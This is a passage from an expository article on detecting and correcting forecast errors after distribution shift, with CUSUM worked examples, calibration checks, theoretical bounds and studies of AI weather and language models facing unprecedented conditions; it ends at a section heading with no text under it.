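# Monitoring and Correcting Forecasts after Distribution Shift

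## Distribution shift, forecast errors and the two responses to them

A forecasting system uses past data to predict something not yet observed, such as tomorrow's parcel volume or next quarter's inflation. Because the system is fitted to past data, its accuracy depends on the future resembling the past. When the process behind the data changes, which statisticians and machine-learning researchers call distribution shift, the system keeps producing forecasts suited to the old process, and its errors grow or start to fall mostly in one direction. The two broad responses are detection methods, which monitor the data and raise an alarm when something seems to have changed, and feedback methods, which use the system's recent errors to adjust its next forecasts, without an alarm.

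Gardner (1985), in *CUSUM vs Smoothed-Error Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, described how undetected shifts in demand affect large inventories. Customer service deteriorates after a rise, and excess stock builds up after a fall. Central banks face the same problem. The Bank of England made large forecast errors as UK consumer price inflation climbed from mid-2021 to over 9% in 2022. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2025) study this episode in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors* and argue that a run of growing errors with the same sign most likely comes from a sudden, unexpected shift.

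### Forecasts, errors and calibration

*Online detection of forecast model inadequacies using forecast errors* (Grundy, Killick and Svetunkov, 2025) defines a forecasting model as a principled way of turning observed data into a prediction, either a single number (a point forecast) or a probability distribution. The training distribution is the process that generated the data used to fit the model, such as two years of orders. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) calls this the source distribution and contrasts it with the target distribution, which generates the data the model has to predict now. Distribution shift is any difference between the two.

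The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. If a warehouse forecasts 20 thousand orders and 21.3 thousand arrive, the error is +1.3 thousand.

Suppose this warehouse forecasts each day's orders one day ahead, using the day of the week and the temperature. For the first 99 days the model is as good as it can be, and its errors, in thousands of orders, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On day 100 mean demand rises by 1,000 orders, regardless of the day of the week or the temperature, and stays at the higher level. Econometricians call a sudden change in the mean of a series a location shift. Unless stated otherwise, the forecast does not adapt, so from day 100 the errors have mean 1 and the same standard deviation. A shift of this size matters to the people who staff the warehouse,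 but a single day's error is not enough to identify it, because errors above +1 occur on about 16% of days before the shift and 50% of days after it.

A good forecast also comes with a statement of its uncertainty, such as a prediction interval, which is a range issued in advance that should contain the outcome with a stated frequency. On a day when the warehouse forecasts 20, its 90% interval runs from about 18.4 to 21.6. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and *Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (2021) uses it to check wind forecasts. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (2024) states that an interval should, over time, contain roughly its stated percentage of observations. If the true coverage is 90%, the share over 100 independent days still has a standard deviation of 3 percentage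 points, so a share of 87% is no cause for concern, but 80% is.

Calibration is the broader property. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define it as the statistical consistency between forecast distributions and outcomes. For example, if rain forecasts are calibrated, it rains on three in ten of the days with a 30% forecast. They distinguish calibration from sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast distribution is and depends only on the forecasts. A warehouse that forecast "between zero and a million orders" every day would always be right, but the range would be too wide to use for planning. They therefore recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

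A standard check on calibration is the probability integral transform (PIT), which is the cumulative probability that the forecast gave to values up to the observed outcome. If the warehouse's forecast is a normal distribution with mean 20 and standard deviation 1, an outcome of 20 has a PIT of 0.5 and an outcome of 21 has a PIT of 0.84. When the forecasts are calibrated, PIT values spread evenly between 0 and 1. According to *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (2025), a histogram of PIT values with peaks at both ends means that the forecast intervals are too narrow, and one with a hump in the middle means that they are too wide.

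But a flat PIT histogram does not prove that the forecasts are good. In each of 10,000 simulated rounds, Gneiting and colleagues drew a number μ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and issues that second distribution as the forecast. A "climatological" forecaster issues a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 2 every time. Both produce essentially flat PIT histograms, the climatological forecaster because outcomes over many rounds follow the distribution it issues. A forecaster who switched from the first method to the second would double the error variance without changing the histogram, so monitoring only PIT values can miss a loss of accuracy.

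### Kinds of shift

Write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y)

Here P(Y | X) is the distribution of the outcome at given inputs, and P(X | Y) the distribution of the inputs among cases with a given outcome. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict students' performance, reads the usual types of shift off this identity:

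- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. A heatwave brings temperatures that are rare in the warehouse's records, but orders at any given temperature are what they always were.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same. In an epidemic more patients have the disease, while those who have it show the same symptoms as before.
- Concept shift, or concept drift: P(Y | X) changes. A competitor closes, and a Tuesday at 15 degrees now brings more orders than it used to.

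The jump on day 100 is a concept shift because the distribution of weekdays and temperatures stays the same, while mean demand rises by 1 for every combination of weekday and temperature.

The four terms belong to one identity, so one rarely changes alone. Webb, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Characterizing Concept Drift*, point out that P(Y) cannot change unless P(X) or P(Y | X) does, and they give a factory example. Products A and B each make up half of output, and 10% of each is defective. An improvement then halves A's defect rate to 5%. The product mix stays the same, so this is only a concept shift, but the overall defect rate drops from 10% to 7.5%, and A's share of defective items drops from a half to a third. An inspector who saw only the defective items would notice that their composition had changed, and could easily blame the product mix.

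The terminology is inconsistent, as Webb and colleagues complained. They and many others use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, "virtual drift" for a change in P(X), and "real drift" for a change in P(Y | X). Tasche uses "prior probability shift" as another name for label shift, while Webb and colleagues list it as a common name for a change in P(Y | X). It is safer to check which probability an author means than to rely on the term.

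Shifts also differ in speed. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) records a start and an end for each shift and calls the distance between them its width. A sudden shift has width zero. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives as examples the change in consumer behaviour at the start of COVID-19 and a quick equipment failure. Slower shifts can be gradual or incremental. In a gradual shift, the old and new processes coexist for a while, and a growing share of observations comes from the new one. In an incremental shift, a single process changes in small steps.

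Suppose the warehouse's demand rises by 1 over 100 days in either of these slower ways. In the gradual version, each day is at either the old level or the new one, and the proportion of days at the new level climbs steadily. In the incremental version, the mean rises by 0.01 a day. The expected error on any given day is the same in both. Halfway through, however, the error variance is 1.25 in the gradual version and still 1 in the incremental one, because mixing two levels adds variance. The early days are hard to interpret in both versions. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) notes that in gradual drift, the first few observations from a new source are easy to mistake for random noise.

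Some changes also recur, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as the example. Whether a season counts as a shift in the relation between inputs and outcome depends on what the inputs are. If they include the calendar month, a December rush is an ordinary movement in X that the model can use. Otherwise, the relation between inputs and orders changes every December and reverts in January.

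### Asking whether something changed, or adjusting without asking

A detector is a rule that decides, at each step in a stream of data, whether to raise an alarm. Grundy and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, which has two phases. In the first, the analyst fits the model to a fixed stretch of data and measures how its errors behave under normal conditions. In the second, the model is put into use, and the detector compares each new error with those from the first phase. A change in the mean of the errors indicates that the forecasts have become biased, and a change in their variance indicates that the prediction intervals are now too wide or too narrow. The detector does not correct the model, so someone has to rebuild it after an alarm.

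The method comes from factory inspection, where inspectors already used Shewhart charts. These test each observation separately, which works for large, abrupt shifts but ignores recent history, according to lecture slides from the University of the Aegean. A common version raises an alarm when a single value lies more than three standard deviations from its target. Applied to the warehouse's errors, it would raise a false alarm about once in 370 days and take 44 days on average to detect the jump on day 100. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page published the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which adds up evidence of a change and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. This helps because a persistent bias accumulates faster than noise. The warehouse's bias is no larger than the noise on any one day, but over the 16 days from day 100 the errors sum to 16 on average, with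 a standard deviation of only 4.

Page also defined a measure for judging such schemes, the average run length, which is the expected number of articles an inspector samples before taking action. While production is good, it measures how rarely false alarms interrupt the work, and is now called the average run length to false alarm. Once production has gone bad, it measures how much scrap the factory makes before anyone steps in. This corresponds to the detection delay, the number of observations between a change and the alarm. Cerqueira and colleagues describe the general trade-off between accuracy and delay, in which more data should make a detector more accurate but waiting for it makes the alarm later.

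*The Use of Cumulative Sum (Cusum) Techniques* (Harrison and Davies, 1964) applied the chart to routine forecasts of product demand at Imperial Chemical Industries in Macclesfield, ten years after its introduction in factories. The chart could be used to detect changes in the pattern of customer demand when demand was fairly steady, or to check whether the forecasting system was still adequate when changes were more frequent. Harrison and Davies also studied how to tell a change in trend from a change in the mean level, which determines how the forecast should be corrected, and simplified the scheme so that a computer could run it. Cerqueira and colleagues (2026) still list CUSUM among the prominent detectors.

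Feedback adjusts forecasts without first determining whether anything has changed. Its simplest form is intercept correction, which adds an estimate of the recent average error to the next forecast. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) traces the practice to the econometricians Clements and Hendry and notes that it removes much of the bias after a shift in level but adds variance when no shift has occurred. If the warehouse added the average of the model's last ten errors to each forecast, the error variance would be 1.1 instead of 1 while nothing changed, and the whole bias would be gone by day 110. Feedback can also adjust prediction intervals. Adaptive conformal inference, for instance, widens them after a miss and narrows them after a hit.

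*Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate* (2026) applies the same idea to a large neural network for weather forecasting, correcting its forecasts online in strict time order. Some of the network's errors persist in the same places from one forecast cycle to the next, especially near the ground. The method tracks these using past errors already verified against observations. Other errors depend on the current state of the atmosphere and need a correction that responds to it. A gate for each weather variable controls how much of the correction for persistent errors enters the forecast.

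A detector needs a record of normal behaviour, a threshold, and people ready to act on an alarm, while a feedback rule needs only a choice of how strongly to react to each error. Both need outcomes soon after the forecasts are made. The warehouse has each day's orders by that night, but a lender may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults. When outcomes arrive late, Cerqueira and colleagues call monitoring a model's performance impractical, and analysts instead watch the distribution of the inputs or of the predictions. This can reveal a covariate shift, but detecting a change in P(Y | X) typically requires outcomes. For example, a detector that received only the warehouse's weekdays and temperatures would be no more likely to raise an alarm after day 100 than before it. Tasche states that without outcomes from the new process or assumptions about the kind of shift, meaningful prediction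 is not feasible, even when inputs from the new process are available.

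## How forecasts get worse after a shift

Once outcomes arrive, the damage from a shift is easy to calculate, and the warehouse's jump on day 100 is about the simplest case there is. A forecast's mean squared error equals the variance of its errors plus the square of their mean. Before the jump this comes to 1 + 0² = 1, and after it to 1 + 1² = 2. The 90% interval still reaches 1.645 either side of the forecast, but the errors now centre on 1, so the share of outcomes inside the interval is

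Φ(1.645 − 1) − Φ(−1.645 − 1) = 0.741 − 0.004 ≈ 0.74

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. The misses also become lopsided. Orders used to exceed the top of the interval on one day in 20 and now do so on about one in four, while days below the bottom almost disappear. A manager who staffs for the top of the interval runs short five times as often as before, which is a good deal worse than a 16-point drop in coverage sounds.

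Because the shift enters the error as a square, small shifts cost little and large ones a lot:

| Rise in mean demand (thousands) | Mean squared error | Coverage of the 90% interval | Days above the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 90% | 5% |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 89% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 86% | 13% |
| 1 | 2.00 | 74% | 26% |
| 2 | 5.00 | 36% | 64% |

A rise of 250 orders a day is a real shift, but it lowers coverage by one percentage point, which is less than coverage over 100 days varies by chance.

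### Where the extra error comes from

Let r(x) be the expected squared error at inputs x, such as a Tuesday at 15 degrees. The overall error is the average of r(x) over the inputs that occur, so its change after a shift splits exactly into two sums over x:

new error − old error = Σ [P_new(x) − P_old(x)] r_old(x) + Σ P_new(x) [r_new(x) − r_old(x)]

The first sum is the effect of the change in inputs, and the second is the effect of the change in how inputs relate to the outcome. For the jump on day 100, the first sum is 0 and the second is 1.

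If a model matches the true relation everywhere, the first sum does not raise its error unless outcomes are noisier at the new inputs. Real models match the relation, at best, over the range of their training data. Suppose orders rise by 100 for each degree up to 30 and then level off, and the warehouse has no records of hotter days. A straight line matches the relation up to 30 degrees, but at 38 degrees it forecasts 800 orders too many, and the mean squared error there is 1 + 0.8² = 1.64. If a fifth of the days in a new summer are that hot, the average error rises to 1.13, even though the relation between temperature and orders has not changed. This is extrapolation error. More records from mild summers would not have prevented it, because they fit both a line that keeps rising and a curve that levels off after 30 degrees.

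Climate emulators, which are neural networks trained to imitate physics-based models, have a version of this problem. *AI and climate modeling update* (Gavin, 2026) describes a benchmarking project in which emulators did well at the short-term forecasts they were built for, but responded in diverse and mostly unreliable ways to a uniform rise in ocean temperature. In the training data, tomorrow's weather usually resembles today's. An emulator fitted to that pattern keeps predicting similar weather after the sea suddenly warms, whereas a physics-based model would warm up.

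The second sum depends on how the relation changes. Suppose each extra degree used to add 100 orders and now adds 200, while demand at the average temperature of 15 degrees stays the same. If temperatures have a standard deviation of 5 degrees, the mean squared error rises to 1.25. The forecasts are too low on warm days and too high on cold ones, so the average error remains zero and the expected total number of orders doesn't change. After the jump in the mean, the errors don't cancel, and thirty days later the warehouse has received, on average, 30 thousand more orders than it planned for. Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdowns and UK inflation in 2022 both shifted in one direction like this.

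### A bound on the error under a new distribution

How bad can the error get? The best-known general answer comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns rules that make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether orders will exceed the warehouse's capacity. Let h be a rule from some class of rules, and let ε_old(h) and ε_new(h) be its error rates before and after the shift. Then

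ε_new(h) ≤ ε_old(h) + ½d + λ

The divergence d measures how far the inputs have moved, in a way that matters to this class of rules. It is twice the largest difference, across all pairs of rules in the class, between how often the two rules disagree on old inputs and how often they disagree on new ones. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of old and new error that any single rule in the class achieves.

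To prove the bound, let h* be the rule that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on a new case, either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so ε_new(h) is at most ε_new(h*) plus their rate of disagreement on new inputs. That rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on old inputs by at most ½d. On old inputs they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at a rate of at most ε_old(h) + ε_old(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

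An analyst can estimate the first term from past data and the second from inputs alone. Estimating λ requires new outcomes, because it includes the error rate of h* on them. Ben-David and colleagues assume that some rule does well both before and after the shift, which makes λ small, but the analyst wants to know whether this is true after a particular shift.

Suppose the warehouse's capacity is 20.5 thousand orders. On days with a forecast of 20 thousand, the rule "orders will stay within capacity" is wrong 31% of the time before the jump and 69% after it. The inputs are distributed as before, so d = 0. The only two rules available are always yes and always no, and for either one, the error rates before and after the jump sum to 1, so λ = 1. The bound on the new error rate is therefore 0.31 + 0 + 1 = 1.31, which is no help because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Without the jump, λ would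 have been 0.62 and the bound 0.93, but the analyst cannot distinguish the two cases without new outcomes.

A related bound in lecture notes by Tian (2024), *Lecture 2*, separates the causes more cleanly, with one term for the distance between the old and new input distributions and another for the average gap between the old and new input-outcome relations. But estimating that gap also requires new outcomes. Theory can therefore identify what might make forecasts worse, but how much worse they get has to be learned from experience.

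### Storms missing from the training data

AI weather models are useful for studying how forecasts get worse after a shift, because researchers can control the training data. Most of these models are neural networks trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. Their average scores now match or beat those of the best physics-based models, which solve the equations of atmospheric motion.

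In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained the AI weather model FourCastNet after deleting every sample in which sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. As a control, they trained another version on a dataset of the same size, made by removing samples at random while keeping the strong storms. They trained each version five times from different starting weights, then tested it on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

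The control performed about as well as the version trained on all the data, but the version trained without strong storms did worse. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, nearly all forecasts from the first two versions dropped below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5, while those from the restricted version stayed above 980. When Sun and colleagues started the restricted version from a storm stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. This is about the worst kind of error for a warning service because nothing in the forecast indicates that it is unreliable.

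But the restricted version matched the others on almost everything else, including global weather, weaker cyclones, and even the tracks of the Category 5 storms, which depend mainly on large-scale winds that are not rare. Removing a quarter of the training data, including every strong tropical storm, barely changed the usual scores.

Two other versions of the model were trained without strong storms from just one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. Both did much better in the missing basin than the version trained without strong storms from anywhere, and the one without strong Western Pacific storms matched the full model on 3 of the 13 storms tested there. Every training set had included strong cyclones from outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these had not helped the model forecast strong tropical cyclones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the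 different dynamics of the two types, because heat released by condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while temperature contrasts between air masses drive the others.

The same University of Chicago group then looked for this kind of transfer in a real event. In April 2024 a storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours on the area around Dubai, where the training data contained nothing above 33 millimetres. Five days ahead, the AI models GraphCast and AIFS predicted a peak of more than 50 millimetres, while a third, FuXi, stayed below 33. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025; in press at *Science Advances* in 2026) distinguishes two explanations. Either GraphCast and AIFS had extrapolated from weaker storms near Dubai, or they had learned from equally strong storms elsewhere (translocation).

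The evidence favours translocation. The training data contained many storms between 20 and 50 degrees north with similar dynamics and at least as much rain. Tracing how inputs influence the forecast for Dubai showed that both successful models draw on distant conditions, and fine-tuning experiments also supported translocation. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS without those distant storms would be a decisive test, but Sun and colleagues judged it too expensive. Still, the phrase "outside the training data" can mislead, because Dubai's rain was far outside the range of the local record but well within that of the hemisphere.

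*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a result in the other direction. It describes StormGen, a generative rainfall model trained without the 96 storm windows that combined the longest durations with the highest peak intensities, including Hurricane Harvey. Given the first rainfall of each withheld storm, StormGen generated many storms in the withheld range. But it also received a setting for an extreme-storm regime, which FourCastNet did not, and generating a plausible extreme on request is easier than recognising that one is coming.

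### The dispute over record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasts on extremes that occurred naturally, instead of artificially withholding storms. It used temperatures and wind speeds from 2018 and 2020 that broke the 1979–2017 record for that place and calendar month. In 2020 there were about 163,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records, counting each grid point and time separately. The study compared GraphCast, FuXi and a third AI model, Pangu-Weather, with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

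Over all of 2020, the AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, but HRES did better on record-breaking events at nearly every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they would be. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

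Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues dispute that reading in *Beyond the record* (2026), and the warehouse example shows why. Before day 100, nothing has shifted and no better forecast is possible. If the forecast is 20 every day in that period, the days with more than 22 orders average 22.4, so the forecast seems 2.4 too low on those days. On days with more than 23 orders, it seems 3.3 too low. The apparent error grows almost one for one with the threshold. The AI models in the 2020 comparison were trained to minimise average error, so each forecasts something close to the mean of the possible outcomes. HRES instead computes one possible course of the weather, which can be as extreme as the weather itself.

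Zhang and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They repeated the comparison on cases in which the forecast, instead of the outcome, exceeded the record, and HRES still did better. The ranking can also depend on which data are treated as the truth. When Van Velthoven and colleagues reran the 2020 comparison at a two-day lead time, the AI models had smaller errors on temperature records when measured against ERA5, but HRES had smaller errors when measured against its own starting analyses. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors against both.

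A fairer test uses ensembles, sets of forecasts whose spread gives a probability for each outcome. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares two AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based one over land in 2022. For record heat three days ahead, the AI ensembles had Brier scores 21% and 24% lower than the physics ensemble's. The Brier score is the mean squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (counted as 1 or 0), so lower is better. Depending on lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records lay above every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 21% for the AI ensembles. A standard statistical correction, which needs no AI model, reduced the physics ensemble's figure to between 9% and 16%, so many of those misses came from a spread that was too narrow.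 The corrected ensemble still had a worse Brier score than both AI ensembles.

Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on the same year and found that their advantage over the physics ensemble in forecasting heat grew beyond the old record. On a score that covers both the probability and the severity of a record, the four were 18% to 34% better two days ahead at the record itself, and 55% to 62% better at two standard deviations of local variability beyond it. But only 28 observations in the whole year lay that far beyond the record, and much of the gain came from not predicting records that never happened. On those 28, the full forecast distribution of one AI ensemble, WeatherNext 2, was 18% worse than that of the physics ensemble.

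*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) scored forecasts of 41 tropical cyclones from 2025. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, gave better probabilities for storm positions than the physics ensemble for about 90% of the cyclones, but it still underestimated peak winds. GenCast, the other AI model in the comparison, also underestimated them.

*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 journal papers, concludes that physics-based models keep the advantage on record-breaking events. Its formal comparison leaves out preprints, so it omits the ensemble results of October 2026. Those results seem to make it hard to defend the claim that AI models in general cannot forecast record heat, though the same claim about the strongest winds still holds up fairly well. Physics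 World reports that Zhang's group is running its own tests on probabilistic models.

### Does accuracy before a shift predict accuracy after it?

If models keep the same ranking after a shift, a forecaster can choose between them using ordinary data. Some of the weather evidence is encouraging. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) recalibrated the forecasts of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather, FuXi and HRES in the same way before scoring them. Their ranking stayed largely the same as the threshold for an extreme event rose, even to record levels, and GraphCast and FuXi were the most informative in most settings. Because the recalibration used the same data as the scoring, the scores measure how much information the forecasts contain, which may be more than a user could extract in advance.

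General scores don't always predict how well a model forecasts extremes. Two of the AI ensembles that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested were almost 20% worse than the physics ensemble on wind speed in general, yet better on wind records. The retrained FourCastNet is a more serious case, because the version trained without strong storms failed on them even though its forecasts of ordinary weather gave no sign that it would. General scores seem to be a reasonable guide when the new conditions resemble something in the training data, but a poor one when both the training data and the test data lack such conditions.

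The time since training also affects accuracy. Zhang and colleagues note that AI weather models tend to do worse as the test year moves away from the training years. How fast the error grows depends on how the data change. If the warehouse's mean demand climbs by 0.01 a day after training, the mean squared error after t days is 1 + (0.01t)², which is 1.25 after 50 days, 2 after 100, and 5 after 200. If demand instead wanders by independent daily steps with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected errors on those days are 1.5, 2 and 3. The steady climb adds less error at first but much more later, so a check soon after launch can be falsely reassuring.

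Forecasts need not get worse quickly as a model's training data gets older, however. GenCast-mini, a small AI ensemble whose training data ended in 2018, still beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records in 2022, when scored against ERA5. At two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, whose training data ended in 2019, had the largest gains on those records, ahead of WeatherNext 2, whose data ran through 2021. The models also differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of age, but more recent data was evidently not enough to give WeatherNext 2 the largest gains.

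### Language models and events after their training

News changes from year to year in ways that the physics of the atmosphere does not, and language models that answer questions about future events appear to lose accuracy more visibly than weather models. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) introduced Daily Oracle, a benchmark that generates forecasting questions from each day's news. The models it tested kept some ability to predict events, but their accuracy declined smoothly and significantly over time.

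Part of such a decline in accuracy has little to do with forecasting. A model may have read the answer to a question about an event before its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end, so accuracy on older questions partly measures memory. People also keep writing about an event for years, so the training data cover the last months before the cutoff thinly. For that reason alone, we would expect accuracy to decline gradually rather than drop suddenly at the cutoff.

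But the facts behind the questions also change. "Will the prime minister resign this year?" concerns a different person after an election brings in a new prime minister, so a model that has only the wording faces a concept shift. Giving the model recent news articles should help in the same way as giving the warehouse's model the calendar month, by turning a hidden change in the relation into an input. In *Are LLMs Prescient?*, retrieving articles reduced the effect of outdated knowledge, but performance still declined markedly. The paper also tested models that were given the article each question was based on, and it distinguishes missing facts, which retrieval can supply, from internal representations that date from training, which retrieval doesn't change.

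## CUSUM and the delay before an alarm

Because CUSUM adds up evidence of a change, the first step is to measure how much each day's error contributes. Let f₀ be the probability density of the errors before a shift and f₁ their density after it. The log-likelihood ratio of an error e is

ℓ(e) = log [f₁(e) / f₀(e)]

with natural logarithms. It is positive if the error is more likely under the new distribution and negative if it is more likely under the old one. For normal errors with standard deviation 1 whose mean moves from 0 to 1, it simplifies to ℓ(e) = e − 0.5. An error of +2 therefore contributes 1.5 to the case for a jump, and an error of 0 contributes −0.5.

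CUSUM relies on the log-likelihood ratio being negative on average before the change and positive on average after it, a property that *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) calls fundamental. At the warehouse these averages are −0.5 and +0.5. The average after the change is the KL divergence between the new distribution and the old one, which measures the average evidence that a new observation gives for the new distribution. For a shift of δ standard deviations in a normal mean, it equals δ²/2, so a shift half as large gives a quarter as much evidence per day.

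### Adding up the evidence

The analyst can detect the change sooner by measuring how far the running total of ℓ has risen above its lowest point so far, rather than above zero, because the lowest point lies close to the day of the change. A total kept from day 1 drifts down by 0.5 a day and is near −50 by day 99. After the jump it drifts upwards, but it takes about another 99 days to return to zero.

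Veeravalli and Banerjee (2012), in *Quickest Change Detection*, show that maximum likelihood leads to the same quantity. If the change happened on day j, the evidence for it is the sum of ℓ from day j to today. The analyst doesn't know j and so uses whichever day gives the largest sum, or zero if every sum is negative. There is no need to go back over all the past days each time, because the largest sum ending today extends the largest sum ending yesterday:

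S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + ℓ(e_t)), starting from S₀ = 0

The detector raises an alarm the first time S_t exceeds a threshold b.

Practitioners usually write the rule in terms of the errors themselves, measured in standard deviations:

C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + e_t − k), with an alarm when C_t > h

The allowance k is the part of each error that doesn't count as evidence of a shift. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, recommends setting it to half the shift that the analyst wants to catch quickly. This follows from the likelihood version, where the log-likelihood ratio for a shift of δ is δ(e − δ/2). Dividing the ratio and the threshold b by δ gives an allowance of δ/2 and a threshold h = b/δ. At the warehouse δ is 1, so the two versions coincide. To catch falls in demand as well, the analyst runs a second sum that adds −e_t − k each day.

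The likelihood version can also detect changes that leave the mean the same. If the warehouse's errors kept a mean of 0 but their standard deviation rose from 1 to 1.5, the log-likelihood ratio for an error e would be 0.278e² − 0.405, so an error of 3 in either direction would add about 2.1 to the sum. The textbook chapter describes a related chart, based on the square root of the absolute error, which detects a 50% rise in the standard deviation after 19 observations on average and gives a false alarm about once every 250 observations.

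### Eleven days at the warehouse

Here are eleven invented errors around the jump, in thousands of orders, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The sum is zero before day 98.

| Day | Error | Error − 0.5 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 | +0.8 | +0.3 | 0.3 |
| 99 | −0.6 | −1.1 | 0 |
| 100 | +1.7 | +1.2 | 1.2 |
| 101 | +0.2 | −0.3 | 0.9 |
| 102 | +2.1 | +1.6 | 2.5 |
| 103 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 1.7 |
| 104 | +1.4 | +0.9 | 2.6 |
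| 105 | +0.9 | +0.4 | 3.0 |
| 106 | +1.9 | +1.4 | 4.4 |
| 107 | +0.4 | −0.1 | 4.3 |
| 108 | +1.6 | +1.1 | 5.4 |

On day 99 the sum would have fallen to −0.8, so it resets to zero. After the jump it falls on three days but rises overall, and it raises the alarm on day 108, at the ninth error after the change. The largest error in the table is 2.1, so a Shewhart chart with limits at three standard deviations would have raised no alarm.

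The sum also gives a rough date and size for the shift. It was last zero on day 99, which points to day 100 as the first day of the new regime, and the average error since then is 0.5 + 5.4/9 = 1.1. The method happens to work well here, but it can be less accurate. In the textbook chapter's example, the mean of a process with standard deviation 5 rises from 50 to about 56.5 at the eighth observation, and the chart signals at the twelfth. The sum was last zero at the first observation, so the method dates the change six observations too early. Its estimate of the new mean, 55.2, is too low because the average includes data from before the change.

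### Measuring false alarms and delay

Lowering the threshold h makes every alarm come earlier, including the false ones. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with a mean that shifts by only 0.1 standard deviations at observation 500. With a threshold of 2 on the likelihood scale, CUSUM raises the alarm 60 observations after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

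The average run length to false alarm puts a number on the first side of this trade-off. For normal errors, an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund gives both this and the average delay. Let δ be the true shift, Δ = δ − k and H = h + 1.166. Then

average number of observations to an alarm ≈ [exp(−2ΔH) + 2ΔH − 1] / (2Δ²)

or H² when Δ = 0. The formula treats the sum as a continuous random path, and the added 1.166 corrects for daily jumps, which overshoot both the threshold and zero. With no shift, k = 0.5 and h = 5, it gives 938 days. The textbook chapter's numerical calculation gives 465 for a chart that watches for rises and falls, which implies about 931 for one side alone, so the approximation is good. It also shows that the 60 observations in the example of Xie and colleagues were fortunate, since the average delay for that shift and threshold is about 250.

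A false alarm can come well before the average of 938 days. Times to a false alarm are distributed almost like the waiting times of a rare random event, so the chance of one is about 10% in the first 99 days and about a third in the first year.

Delay is harder to summarise, because it depends on when the change happens and on where the sum stands at that moment. No detector has the shortest delay for every possible date. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, therefore judged detectors by their worst case. Write T for the time of the alarm and ν for the first observation after the change. Lorden's measure is the largest value of

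E_ν[ max(T − ν + 1, 0) | e₁, …, e_{ν−1} ]

over all change dates ν and all histories of errors before the change. Pollak (1985), in *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution*, used the less pessimistic E_ν[T − ν | T ≥ ν], which averages over the histories that have not yet produced an alarm and takes the worst case over dates only. The two also count differently. An alarm on the day of the change is a delay of 1 for Lorden and 0 for Pollak, so the alarm on day 108 has a delay of 9 or 8.

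For CUSUM the two measures agree, apart from that one day. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that this is because the sum can never be below zero, so the worst time for a change is when the sum is zero, as it is on the first day of monitoring. Siegmund's formula assumes the sum starts at zero. After a chart has been running for months, the sum is often somewhat above zero when the change comes, and at the warehouse this shortens the average delay by about a day.

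### Why the delay grows with a logarithm

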